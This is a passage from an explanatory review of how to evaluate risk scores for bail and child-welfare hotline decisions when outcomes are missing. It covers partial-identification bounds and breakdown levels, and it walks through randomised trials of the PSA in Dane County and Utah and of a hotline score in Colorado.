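For the 100 defendants, this is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.22. The analyst doesn't know that δ is 0.30, so they supply a lowest and a highest value for it. Setting both to zero assumes unconfoundedness, and setting them to −0.10 and 0.90 gives the worst-case bounds.

Older methods of this kind limit how far hidden information could have shifted the odds of the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think such a limit is hard to judge when people made the decisions, and they prefer to limit the outcomes directly. They show that each of the main older methods implies a particular limit on outcomes, so an analyst can convert a limit on the odds into a limit on outcomes.

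The simplest limit is a multiplier, as in the table. A limit can also come from a proxy, which is a second outcome that is related to the first and recorded for everybody. Suppose all 100 defendants are arrested again years later, and this time a judge releases them all. Among the 60 released the first time, 90% either miss court both times or attend both times. Among the 40 held the first time, 35% miss court on the second occasion. If 90% of these 40 would also have behaved the same way both times, between 25% and 45% of them would have missed court if released the first time. The rate for all 100 is then between 16% and 24%. The weak point is the assumption that behavior is equally consistent in both groups, since time in jail may change how people behave later.

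Differences between judges can also supply a limit. Of the 100 people who came before the lenient judge in the last section, 18 missed court and 10 stayed in jail, so between 18% and 28% would have missed court if everyone had been released. The strict judge's cases give a range of 9% to 49%. Both judges saw similar defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 18% to 28%.

Kolesár and colleagues bounded the misconduct rate under universal release using about 595,000 New York cases, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. For Black defendants, the overall figures alone put the rate between 23% and 53%. Combining the ranges for 167 judges, or small groups of judges, narrowed the range to 32.3%–43.5%. For white defendants, the range was 28.1%–39.2%.

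### Error rates and breakdown levels

The same limits give bounds on a score's accuracy. For measures such as the true positive rate, the missing outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator, so Rambachan and colleagues search for the combinations of missing outcomes that make the fraction as large and as small as possible.

In the hotline example, one model flags type A and another flags type B. Suppose that, within each type, the families the county investigated were between two thirds and one and a half times as risky as the families it screened out. The first model then catches between 67% and 82% of the families who would have another report without an investigation, and the second catches between 18% and 33%. The ranges don't overlap, so the first model is better.

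An analyst can also ask how wrong unconfoundedness would have to be before this conclusion failed. Here, the investigated type A families would have to be only a third as risky as the type A families screened out, and the investigated type B families three times as risky as the type B families screened out. Each model would then catch half. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold, here a factor of three, the breakdown level. An analyst who reports it doesn't have to choose a limit, and people who know the hotline can decide whether a factor of three is believable.

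Their data come from lending. Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave them records of 372,346 applications for personal loans from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and the bank could see defaults only on those. A score fitted to the funded loans had a mean squared error 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. The bounds on this difference excluded zero until the researchers allowed unfunded applicants to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. There was also a small difference in how well the score ranked applicants in the two income groups, but the bounds on it already included zero at a factor of 1.25.

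The choice of limit would also affect who gets a loan. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to one that allows for the possibility that unfunded applicants are up to twice as risky would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

Applying the method to bail would require case-level records of facts, decisions and outcomes, and every type of defendant would need to have some chance of release. The bank's data already resemble cash bail in one respect, since a loan goes ahead only if the applicant accepts the terms, much as a defendant given cash bail is released only if someone pays.

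It is harder to set a limit that people who know the court would defend. The bank's 1.69 is not evidence of how much riskier jailed defendants are, but if cases rotate among judges, the court's own data can supply the limit. A hotline analyst studying re-referral would have to treat outcomes after an investigation as missing. Hospital visits for injuries might serve as a proxy, but an investigation could prevent some of those too.

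### Sensitivity analysis on bail records

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) tried a different approach in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, using 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large city. Judges released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 15% of those released missed court. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of that group missed court.

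The researchers assume that each defendant has one hidden trait, such as seeming responsible, that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They start with a wide range of possible strengths for these effects and give more weight to those that fit the records better. This produces a range of likely outcomes for each release policy they consider.

The bands were narrow for policies close to what judges already did and wider for policies further from it. For policies that released nearly everyone, the usual estimate from recorded facts fell below the band, as expected if judges had set bail for people who were riskier than their files showed. Even after this adjustment, some policies released more people without bail than the judges did and had fewer missed court dates.

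To check the bands, the researchers built artificial data in which they knew both outcomes for every defendant, then hid most of the recorded facts. The bands contained the true results and were wider when more was hidden. An older method, which assumes that a hidden trait can double or triple the odds of bail and of missing court, often missed the true results. But the test data came from the same kind of model used for the bands, so the method could do worse on data from real courts. How narrow a band is also depends partly on the assumed form of the hidden trait.

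Hidden information can also make a model rank people's risk in the wrong order. Jung and colleagues imagine judges who set bail for young men, the riskiest group, and release everyone else. An analyst who sees age but not gender finds that 5% of released young people miss court, compared with 10% of older people, and wrongly concludes that young people are less risky. The researchers think such reversals are uncommon in practice. If a model understates everyone's risk by the same factor, a court that sets bail for the riskiest tenth will still choose the same people as it would with accurate estimates.

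*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into the risk score. The motivating example is homelessness services, where caseworkers may learn things in conversation that they never record. The method assumes a limit on how much hidden information could have affected past decisions, then fits the score that performs best in the worst case within that limit. In partly simulated tests, it reduced calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods and by up to 9.8% compared with the best recent method.

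The method also assumes that past decision-makers' extra information improved their decisions on average. That may be reasonable for caseworkers who know their clients, but it is doubtful for bail, because judges' departures from their usual pattern in the New York study seemed to add more noise than information.

### Predicting what a new score would do to decisions

A court that has run a trial of one score may later want to replace it with another without running a second trial. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, work out bounds on what would happen if judges saw the new score. Their main assumption is that, for any one person, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that officials trust more accurate models more, so these models' correct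 predictions help more and their wrong ones do more harm. A third, optional assumption is that a judge who receives no alert behaves as if there were no model.

Suppose the new score would raise an alert about a defendant when the old score did not, and the defendant would have missed court if released. The outcome with the new alert should be at least as good as the average for similar defendants without an alert, so that average is a lower bound. If the new alert is wrong, the same average is an upper bound. Where no assumption applies, the method uses the best or worst possible outcome as the bound.

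Trial data can disprove these assumptions but not confirm them. The main assumption is false if defendants about whom one trialled model was correct did worse, on average, than similar defendants about whom another model was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,891 defendants from a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. They kept the defendants' real characteristics and scores but simulated the judges' decisions and the missed court dates. Outcomes ran from 0 to 1, with a large penalty for missing court and a small one for having to post bail. In one experiment, the simulated trial issued alerts for 28% of defendants, and the new rule would issue them for 80%. The method put the average outcome under the new rule between 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. Across five experiments, the bounds always contained the true value and were 0.12 to 0.45 wide, compared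 with 0.28 to 0.80 for an earlier method.

The method works best when someone can eventually establish whether each prediction was correct, as with a medical diagnosis. In bail, the outcomes needed to do this are missing for people whom the judge held or gave cash bail. When the researchers hid these outcomes in one of the five experiments, the bounds widened from 0.14 to 0.20 and still contained the true value. But the simulated judges acted only on recorded facts and alerts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when a judge knew more.

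### When wide bounds still settle a comparison

Critics often say that bounds are too wide to guide anyone, and the evidence partly supports them. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) write in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that their own ranges tend to be uninformative without further assumptions. In the extreme case of the New York release quota, random assignment alone left a range of 0% to 100% for the misconduct rate among the newly released defendants.

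Modest assumptions narrowed the bounds considerably. Kolesár and colleagues assumed that any additional people judges released would be riskier, on average, than those already released but safer than those still held. For Black defendants, this assumption put the rate among the newly released between 32% and 67%. When they instead used the Brazilian data to limit disagreement between judges, the range was 45% to 58%, or 26% to 77% after allowing for chance.

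The complaint is weaker when the choice is between two policies that mostly agree. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants whose files vary, and 6 of the 60 miss court. A policy based on a score would differ from the judge's decisions in eight cases. It would hold six people the judge released, five of whom missed court, and release two the judge held. A decision is correct here if it releases someone who would come to court or holds someone who wouldn't.

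The score makes between two and six more correct decisions than the judge, with no assumption about what the judge knew. It makes four more on the six people it would newly jail, and between two fewer and two more on the two it would release. Another 38 people stay in jail under both policies, so their unknown outcomes affect both totals equally. Taken separately, the judge makes between 54 and 94 correct decisions and the score between 58 and 98. Subtracting one range from the other gives a much wider bound, from 36 fewer to 44 more, because it lets those 38 outcomes differ between the policies. The score may still not be the better policy, because it jails four more people and this measure treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

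Guerdan and colleagues developed this way of cancelling shared uncertainty and applied it to about 48,000 records from a healthcare programme for high-risk patients, using an artificial copy of the data to protect patients' privacy. They compared an algorithm deciding alone with doctors deciding with its help, assuming a limit on the doctors' hidden information. Their bounds showed that the algorithm alone would do worse at leaving out only low-risk patients, in every group except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over.

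Bounds have also answered questions about bail. Kolesár and colleagues concluded, after allowing for chance, that releasing everyone in New York would raise the misconduct rate among Black defendants by at least 6.3 percentage points, from 22.9%. They also estimated that the racial gap in release rates among defendants with the same potential for misconduct was between 4.0 and 8.2 points.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove that the records are sometimes enough to find a yes-or-no algorithm that is more accurate than the existing one for both of two groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. The new algorithm also leaves the difference between the groups' intervention rates no larger than before. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied this result to real data, so nobody knows how often a court or county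 would find such an algorithm.

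## Randomised trials of risk scores for judges

A court can randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees a risk score, although no court would randomly choose whom to jail. Defendants with and without scores shown to the judge then differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody records, such as how they behave at the hearing. Researchers can therefore measure how the score changes decisions without assuming anything about why judges decide as they do.

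The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, has organised a series of such trials of the PSA, starting in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial as the first to randomise an algorithmic risk score for judges in real cases. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

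### Why the unseen outcomes cancel

A judge can make a mistake by releasing somebody who is then arrested again, or by setting cash bail for somebody who would not have been arrested again if released. Arrest records show the first kind of mistake, but nobody can observe the second. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial can still measure how much giving judges a risk score changes the total number of mistakes.

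Suppose each group in a trial has 100 defendants.

| Out of 100 defendants | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest | 15 | 14 |
| Released, no new arrest | 55 | 58 |
| Cash bail | 30 | 28 |

Let K be the number of people in each group who would have no new arrest if released. K is unknown, but it is the same for both groups because a lottery formed them. Without the score, the judge released 55 of these people and gave the other K − 55 cash bail they didn't need. With the score, the judge released 58 and gave the other K − 58 unneeded cash bail. The score therefore prevented three unneeded cash bail orders, whatever K is. It also prevented one release that ended in a new arrest, so the judge made four fewer mistakes.

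The exact number of mistakes in each group remains unknown. K must be at least 58, because that many people in the second group stayed out of trouble after release, and at most 85, because 15 people in the first group got into trouble after release. The judge therefore made between 18 and 45 mistakes without the score and between 14 and 41 with it, a difference of four for every possible value of K.

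To write this in general, let S = 1 if the judge sees the score and S = 0 if not. For either value of S,

P(Y(0)=0) = P(Y(0)=0, D=0 | S) + P(Y(0)=0, D=1 | S)

The left side is the same in both groups. The first term on the right is on record, because Y is Y(0) for everyone released. The second term, unneeded cash bail, must therefore fall by exactly as much as the first rises. The change in the error rate is

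[P(Y=1, D=0 | S=1) − P(Y=1, D=0 | S=0)] − [P(Y=0, D=0 | S=1) − P(Y=0, D=0 | S=0)]

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.15) − (0.58 − 0.55) = −0.04. If unneeded cash bail is half as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, the analyst multiplies the second bracket by 0.5.

The formula uses only the outcomes of released defendants, without assuming that they resemble the others. It requires single blinding, which here means that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defendant learns from the judge that his score is high-risk and takes extra care to avoid trouble, his Y(0) depends on which group he was in. K then differs between the groups, and the unseen terms don't cancel.

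### The trial in Dane County

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. On a typical afternoon, 20 to 40 people had first hearings of three to seven minutes each in a courtroom attached to the jail. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave printouts of the score to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer only when the number was even. The county did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each case for two years. One judicial officer, Commissioner Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases.

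The judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond is unsecured, and the county so rarely collected the money that it worked much like release on recognizance. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen, and its procedure for holding someone without bail was too burdensome to use. In practice, a judge who wanted to keep a defendant in jail had to set high cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 defendants, about 40% of the cases in the trial, using only each person's first arrest. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations that the county's matrix produced from the PSA scores.

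| Decision and recommendation | Judge didn't see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge released, score recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge gave cash bail to more of the people for whom the score recommended it and to fewer of the others. Overall leniency did not change, since 705 defendants in each group received a signature bond.

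Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake, or in the total, when judges saw the score. This was true for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. The best simple rule they found was to show the score only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales, which lowered the error rate by one percentage point.

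The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. In Imai and colleagues' published counts from the first version of the interim data, 211 of the 705 people released without the score were arrested again, compared with 202 of the 705 released with it. Applying the formula above to these counts gives a drop of 1.7 points in the error rate, with a standard error of about 3.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 9 points to a rise of nearly 6. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for recorded facts and describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a gain of two or three points would be hard to detect with so few cases.

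Hanson thought the score had improved his decisions. When the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes, he replied, "I'd be astonished." He also said he became better at guessing the score in cases without a printout. If so, the score somewhat influenced his decisions in the comparison group too, and the trial would understate its effect.

Single blinding was also doubtful, because Hanson ordinarily mentioned the score when he announced a decision in front of the defendant, and if he forgot, a member of staff often brought it up. The score could also affect the outcome through supervision. When Hanson referred someone for supervision without setting its level, the pretrial office used the level on the printout if there was one and its own judgment otherwise. Two people with identical bonds could therefore be under different supervision because of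 the random assignment. Nobody knows how much either problem changed behaviour, but both weaken the claim that the design guarantees the cancellation.

### The final results from Dane County

In January 2024 the Lab reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The report found that showing the judge the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when he didn't. Most of the others who would have received a signature bond were given cash bail of $500 or less, which was set for 30% of defendants with the score and 19% without it.

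These shifts had no detectable effect on the rate of new arrests, which was 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA distinguished poorly between high and low risk in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. This comparison has the usual selective labels problem. If the riskiest high scorers never got out of jail, the score would look less predictive than it was.

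The other explanation is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have prevented few new arrests or missed court dates. But they could have spared low-risk people from cash bail and jail, so this explanation doesn't account for why days in jail didn't change.

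### If the score or a language model decided alone

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, but researchers can calculate what the score would have recommended for every defendant. They can then put bounds on the difference in mistakes between the score and the judge by looking only at the cases where the two disagree, as in the last section.

Suppose a judge who doesn't see the score disagrees with it about 30 of 100 defendants. The judge releases 21 people for whom the score recommends cash bail. Six of them are arrested again, so the judge is wrong about six and the score is wrong about 15, which is nine more mistakes. The judge sets cash bail for the other nine people, whom the score would release. It is unknown whether these nine would have been arrested again if released, so over all 30 the score would make between 0 and 18 more mistakes than the judge.

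The other half of the trial narrows this range. Suppose the score would release 63 people in each group. In the first group, the judge released 54 of them, of whom 10 had a new arrest and 44 did not. In the second group, the judge saw the score and released 57, of whom 11 had a new arrest and 46 did not. Because the groups are alike apart from chance, at least 11 of the 63 people in the first group would have had a new arrest if released, and at least 46 would not. So between one and seven of the nine people the judge did not release in the first group would have had a new arrest. The score would therefore make between 2 and 14 more mistakes than the judge.

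With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have imposed substantially more unneeded cash bail than the judge did. They found no clear difference in the share of releases that ended badly. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new arrests, the judge does better if one unneeded cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest. Below that, including when the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. They found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better.

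This result partly reflects Dane County's matrix, which recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Some increase in unneeded cash bail was therefore likely even if the underlying scores ranked people well. The simulated gains in New York came from a different comparison, which held the number of people released at the judges' level. A more lenient matrix in Dane County might have done better without any change to the PSA.

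The same method can test any rule that assigns a decision to every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked whether to release each defendant or set cash bail. In every group of defendants they examined, it would have imposed unneeded cash bail much more often than the judge did. They tested one model with one set of instructions, without the arresting officer's statement or the lawyers' arguments, so newer models with the full file might perform quite differently.

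### An earlier analysis with stronger assumptions

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge decisions only by what would happen after release. Imai, Jiang and their co-authors had earlier used the same trial to ask a more detailed question, which also depends on what would happen under cash bail. They divided defendants into three types:

- A safe defendant would have no new arrest under either decision.
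- A preventable case would have a new arrest only if released.
- A risky defendant would have a new arrest under either decision.

Ideally, a score would make judges stricter with defendants whose arrest cash bail would prevent, and more lenient with those who wouldn't be arrested either way. Randomising the score isn't enough to measure this, because nobody can tell from the records which type a defendant is. The researchers had to assume that cash bail never causes an arrest that release would have avoided. They also had to assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. The judge heard things from the lawyers that the data leave out, so the researchers checked how far their results would change if unrecorded information had influenced both.

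The trial showed little overall effect of the score on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The score may have made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with risky men. The raw counts fit this pattern, as 79% of women received a signature bond without the score and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. But the trial had only about 200 women in each group, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

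### The trial in Utah

The Utah trial was larger than Dane County's and avoided some of its problems. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. The state randomised defendants, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Because Utah's judges decide from a file without a hearing, defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score, which makes single blinding much more credible. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read.

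The table shows the share of cases in each category and, in brackets, the share of those defendants who were arrested again within two years.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 13.3% (9.8%) | 18.0% (11.8%) |
| Judge released against the recommendation | 5.0% (17.4%) | 5.6% (15.9%) |
| Judge set cash bail, score recommended release | 52.7% (14.0%) | 46.1% (14.8%) |
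| Judge set cash bail, score did not recommend release | 29.0% (23.1%) | 30.3% (23.9%) |

The score was harsher than the judge in Dane County, but far more lenient than judges in Utah. There, it recommended release for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who didn't see the score released only 18%, and those who saw it released almost 24%.

Imai and colleagues caution that raw tables like this can't show how often judges decide correctly. But the cancellation formula gives the change in the error rate using only the two rows in which the judge ordered release. Without the score, 2.2% of all defendants were released and rearrested, and 16.1% were released and not rearrested. With the score, the figures were 3.0% and 20.6%. The error rate therefore fell by nearly four percentage points, about four times the standard error.

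For every 1,000 defendants, that means about 45 fewer unneeded cash bail orders and 8 more releases that ended in a new arrest. Anyone who considers such a release more than about five times as bad as an unneeded cash bail order should conclude that the score made decisions worse.

The improvement seems to come mainly from releasing more people. About 16% of the additional people released had a new arrest, compared with 12% of those judges released without the score. When judges release so few people and most defendants are not arrested again, almost anything that leads judges to release more will reduce the number of mistakes. An instruction to release more people might have worked as well, but the trial didn't test one.

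The two trials suggest that a score's effect depends on how its recommendations compare with what judges already do. A court can't assume that its judges will respond as Hanson or Utah's judges did.

More sites were planned. Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs* mentions studies in five Utah counties, one more than Imai and colleagues cover. A report by the Access to Justice Lab (2019) describes a trial in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa, with two years of randomisation and two of follow-up. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues still expected to publish combined results from the sites.

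### Cash bail and the meaning of a correct decision

In these trials, D=1 means an order for cash bail, which often doesn't keep the defendant in jail until trial. In the interim data from Dane County, 110 of the 481 people given cash bail (23%) were arrested again before their case ended, so those 110 must have got out of jail. The rate among people given signature bonds was 29%. Unlike jail, cash bail therefore doesn't reduce everyone's risk of a new arrest to zero. Defendants who stay in jail despite an order for release can't be arrested again, so the order counts as a correct decision in these trials.

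Counting mistakes by Y(0) alone also credits the judge for cash bail that achieves nothing. If a defendant would be arrested again after release, cash bail counts as correct even if the defendant pays it and is arrested anyway. If only about 5% of people in Dane County respond to cash bail, most of the orders that count as correct prevented no misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, but using both requires stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues make those assumptions in their reanalysis of the Utah trial, for which they had the files that judges used.

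New arrests, the outcome in the main published results, are a poor test of whether Hanson was setting bail as the law required. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount necessary to make the defendant return to court, and Greiner and colleagues report that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail depended mainly on the risk of missing the next hearing. Missed court dates are a fairer test, but the score produced no significant improvement on that measure either.

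## A randomised trial of risk scores for hotline workers

Grimon and Mills used hospital records to test whether a risk score helps hotline workers protect children. Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not the county has investigated the family, whereas the judge trials could not show how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, and their analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

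Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared in the trial, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams looked up every referral in the same program, which showed each child's score, from 1 to 20, for one group but not for the control group. The workers knew about the trial and were free to ignore the score. They mentioned it in their notes in 73% of the cases where it was available, and may have looked at it more often.

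### The hospital harm index

The researchers obtained statewide emergency and inpatient records so they could follow children who moved to another county. They started counting visits 30 days after the first referral, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor for an old injury. A child protection agency decides how many cases it opens and strongly influences how many children enter foster care, but it has little control over hospital records.

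Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to abuse or neglect. One kind was avoidable emergency visits, such as for an asthma attack that ordinary care would have prevented. To give rare and common kinds of visit the same weight, they subtracted the control group's average from each count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how much children differ. The harm index is the average of the six results, rescaled in the same way.

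The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to a reduction of almost zero. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than children who did not.

| Kind of visit | Visits per 1,000 children, control group | Change with the score | p-value |
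|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment named in the diagnosis | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six counts fell, but none of these reductions is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

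The clearest difference was among the children with the most worrying hospital records. About 1.5% of the control group were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of the treatment group (p = 0.004). That worst 1% is only about 47 children. One of them had an index 29 standard deviations above the average, which is enough to raise a group's average by about 0.01, a fifth of the total effect. A permutation test, which reshuffles the groups at random to see how often chance produces such a gap, still gives p = 0.04 for the index. The extreme cases therefore don't account for the result, but they make the size of the effect uncertain.

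Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not the teams could see the score. Total hospital visits also hardly changed, so families don't seem to have stopped taking their children to hospital.

### Unplanned analyses and small groups

Researchers preregister a trial by publishing their planned analyses before they see the results, which prevents them from picking the most flattering analyses later. This trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry originally listed many primary outcomes, from the number of characters typed in team notes to school test scores. In September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital data arrived, the researchers added details of the hospital visits they would study, but did not say how they would combine those visits.

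The harm index was therefore an unplanned choice, as Grimon and Mills acknowledge. Four other ways of combining the visits gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The result was weaker for an index that records only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many. That index fell by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.032, so the drop could easily be chance. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the comparison of the worst 1%, or an analysis of children referred in the trial's first year, whom they could follow for longer. In that analysis, the harm index fell by 0.062.

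The analysis leaves out about a third of the 6,852 children whom the software scored and randomised. Some had a sibling already in the trial, for example, and others had calls that never went to a regular team. A programming error overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers also excluded. A later attempt to fix this error moved 80 control children into the group with scores. If the researchers assume that none of those 80 would have had any harmful visits, the index still falls by 0.041, but the p-value rises to 0.10.

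The system could not supply a score for 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, although the team tried to look it up. These children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score.

Re-referrals and foster-care placements did not change detectably. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on placements. Grimon and Mills suggest that re-referrals are a noisy measure of harm, since reports from police more often prove justified than reports from schools. Re-referrals from police fell by 12.5% and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, but both changes could be due to chance. If the researchers had used only the agency's own records, they would have found no clear benefit to children.

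Only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. The gap was 13 points smaller with the score (standard error 11). The researchers emphasise a much larger reduction among children with below-average scores, about 40 points (standard error 18). But some groups in that comparison contain as few as 23 Black children, and the researchers had not preregistered the split into low and high scores. The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores from 1 to 20, found no statistically significant change.

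### Testing whether teams chose better

Since teams didn't investigate more children, any benefit from their decisions must come from choosing different children to investigate. Grimon and Mills test this by looking at children whose first referral the team screened out. The invented numbers below show how the test works for two groups of 100 children, with 30 investigations in each.

| Out of 100 children | Team doesn't see the score | Team sees the score |
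|---|---|---|
| Would go to hospital if nobody investigated | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, investigated | 6 | 9 |
| Of these, screened out | 14 | 11 |

Hospital records show only the bottom row but, as in the judge trials, the lottery makes the top row the same in both groups, apart from chance. If three fewer screened-out children go to hospital in one group, the team must have investigated three more of the children who were in danger in that group.

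In the real trial, the harm index among the 3,266 screened-out children was 0.06 lower when teams could see the score (standard error 0.033), just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Part of the difference may come from later decisions, because some of these children were reported again and the team could then see the score again. The result was similar but less precise for children whom the county never investigated during the trial.

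Better choices about which calls to investigate reduce harm only if investigations help. In the invented example, if every investigation prevented any hospital visit that would otherwise have followed, the totals would be 14 and 11 visits. If investigations prevented none, both totals would be 20.

Grimon and Mills say that better selection could explain the whole reduction in harm, but that would require investigations to be remarkably effective. Screened-out children make up 70% of the sample, so a fall of 0.06 among them accounts for about 0.04 of the overall fall of 0.05. If their lower harm reflects better selection, the investigated children must have been in more danger than those investigated in the control group. They didn't end up with more harm, so investigations would have had to prevent essentially all of the additional harm. Both estimates are too imprecise to take literally,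 but this is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than 0.05.

Other evidence points towards better selection. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited in the control group and on about 11% in the group with scores. Investigators normally didn't see the score, so the score probably didn't make them look harder. Among children with scores of 16 or more, control teams tended to investigate those with fewer worrying hospital visits in the previous six months. That tendency disappeared when teams could see the score, even though they had no access to medical records.

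### Why high scores did not lead to more investigations

Teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and seeing the score barely changed this, so teams following the score doesn't explain the result. Yet the score does predict harm, since control children with higher scores later had a higher harm index.

Grimon and Mills offer two reasons why investigations might not follow the score. First, teams respond mainly to what the caller has just reported, and state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Second, the agency already knows many high-scoring families well. Within the previous year, it had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might add little.

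They suggest that the score could still help by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history. Teams could then concentrate on the new allegation, which the score doesn't use. A high score might also prompt them to ask what had changed since the last report.

The teams' notes give this idea some support. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.06) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.04). The drop in harm was also concentrated in the half of cases whose notes expressed uncertainty, where extra clarity should be most useful.

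But the word counts are weak evidence. "Prior" may simply refer to the family history that the score already covers. In the registry entry, the researchers had proposed looking for different words, ones about the severity of the current allegation. They also can't rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about family history. The original plan included a group of households for which teams would see an explanation of the risk factors but no score. That might have helped answer the question, but the county asked for a simpler trial.

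### Decisions by the score alone

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score, so Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened in the control group if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Each child then falls into one of four cells.

| | Score would investigate | Score would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome on record | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
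| Team screened out | Try a range of values for how much an investigation would help | Outcome on record |

Teams' decisions had little to do with the score, so decisions based on the score would match the teams' decisions, and have recorded outcomes, for only a little over half the children. If the two sets of decisions were completely unrelated, they would agree on investigating 9 of every 100 children and on screening out 49. Outcomes for the other 42 would have to be estimated using assumptions.

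The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because the team's investigations can be dropped without any loss while those the score recommends can still count as gains. Under this assumption, the score can't do worse than the control teams, so beating them would prove nothing. The useful comparison is with teams that saw the score.

Those teams did better than the score alone would have done in its best case, unless an investigation lowers a child's harm index by at least one standard deviation, in which case the results were about equal. A benefit that large is unlikely, because it is about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The difference between the teams and the score was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that teams with a score outperform the score alone. But it is evidence that the county would not have gained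 much by letting the score make the decisions.

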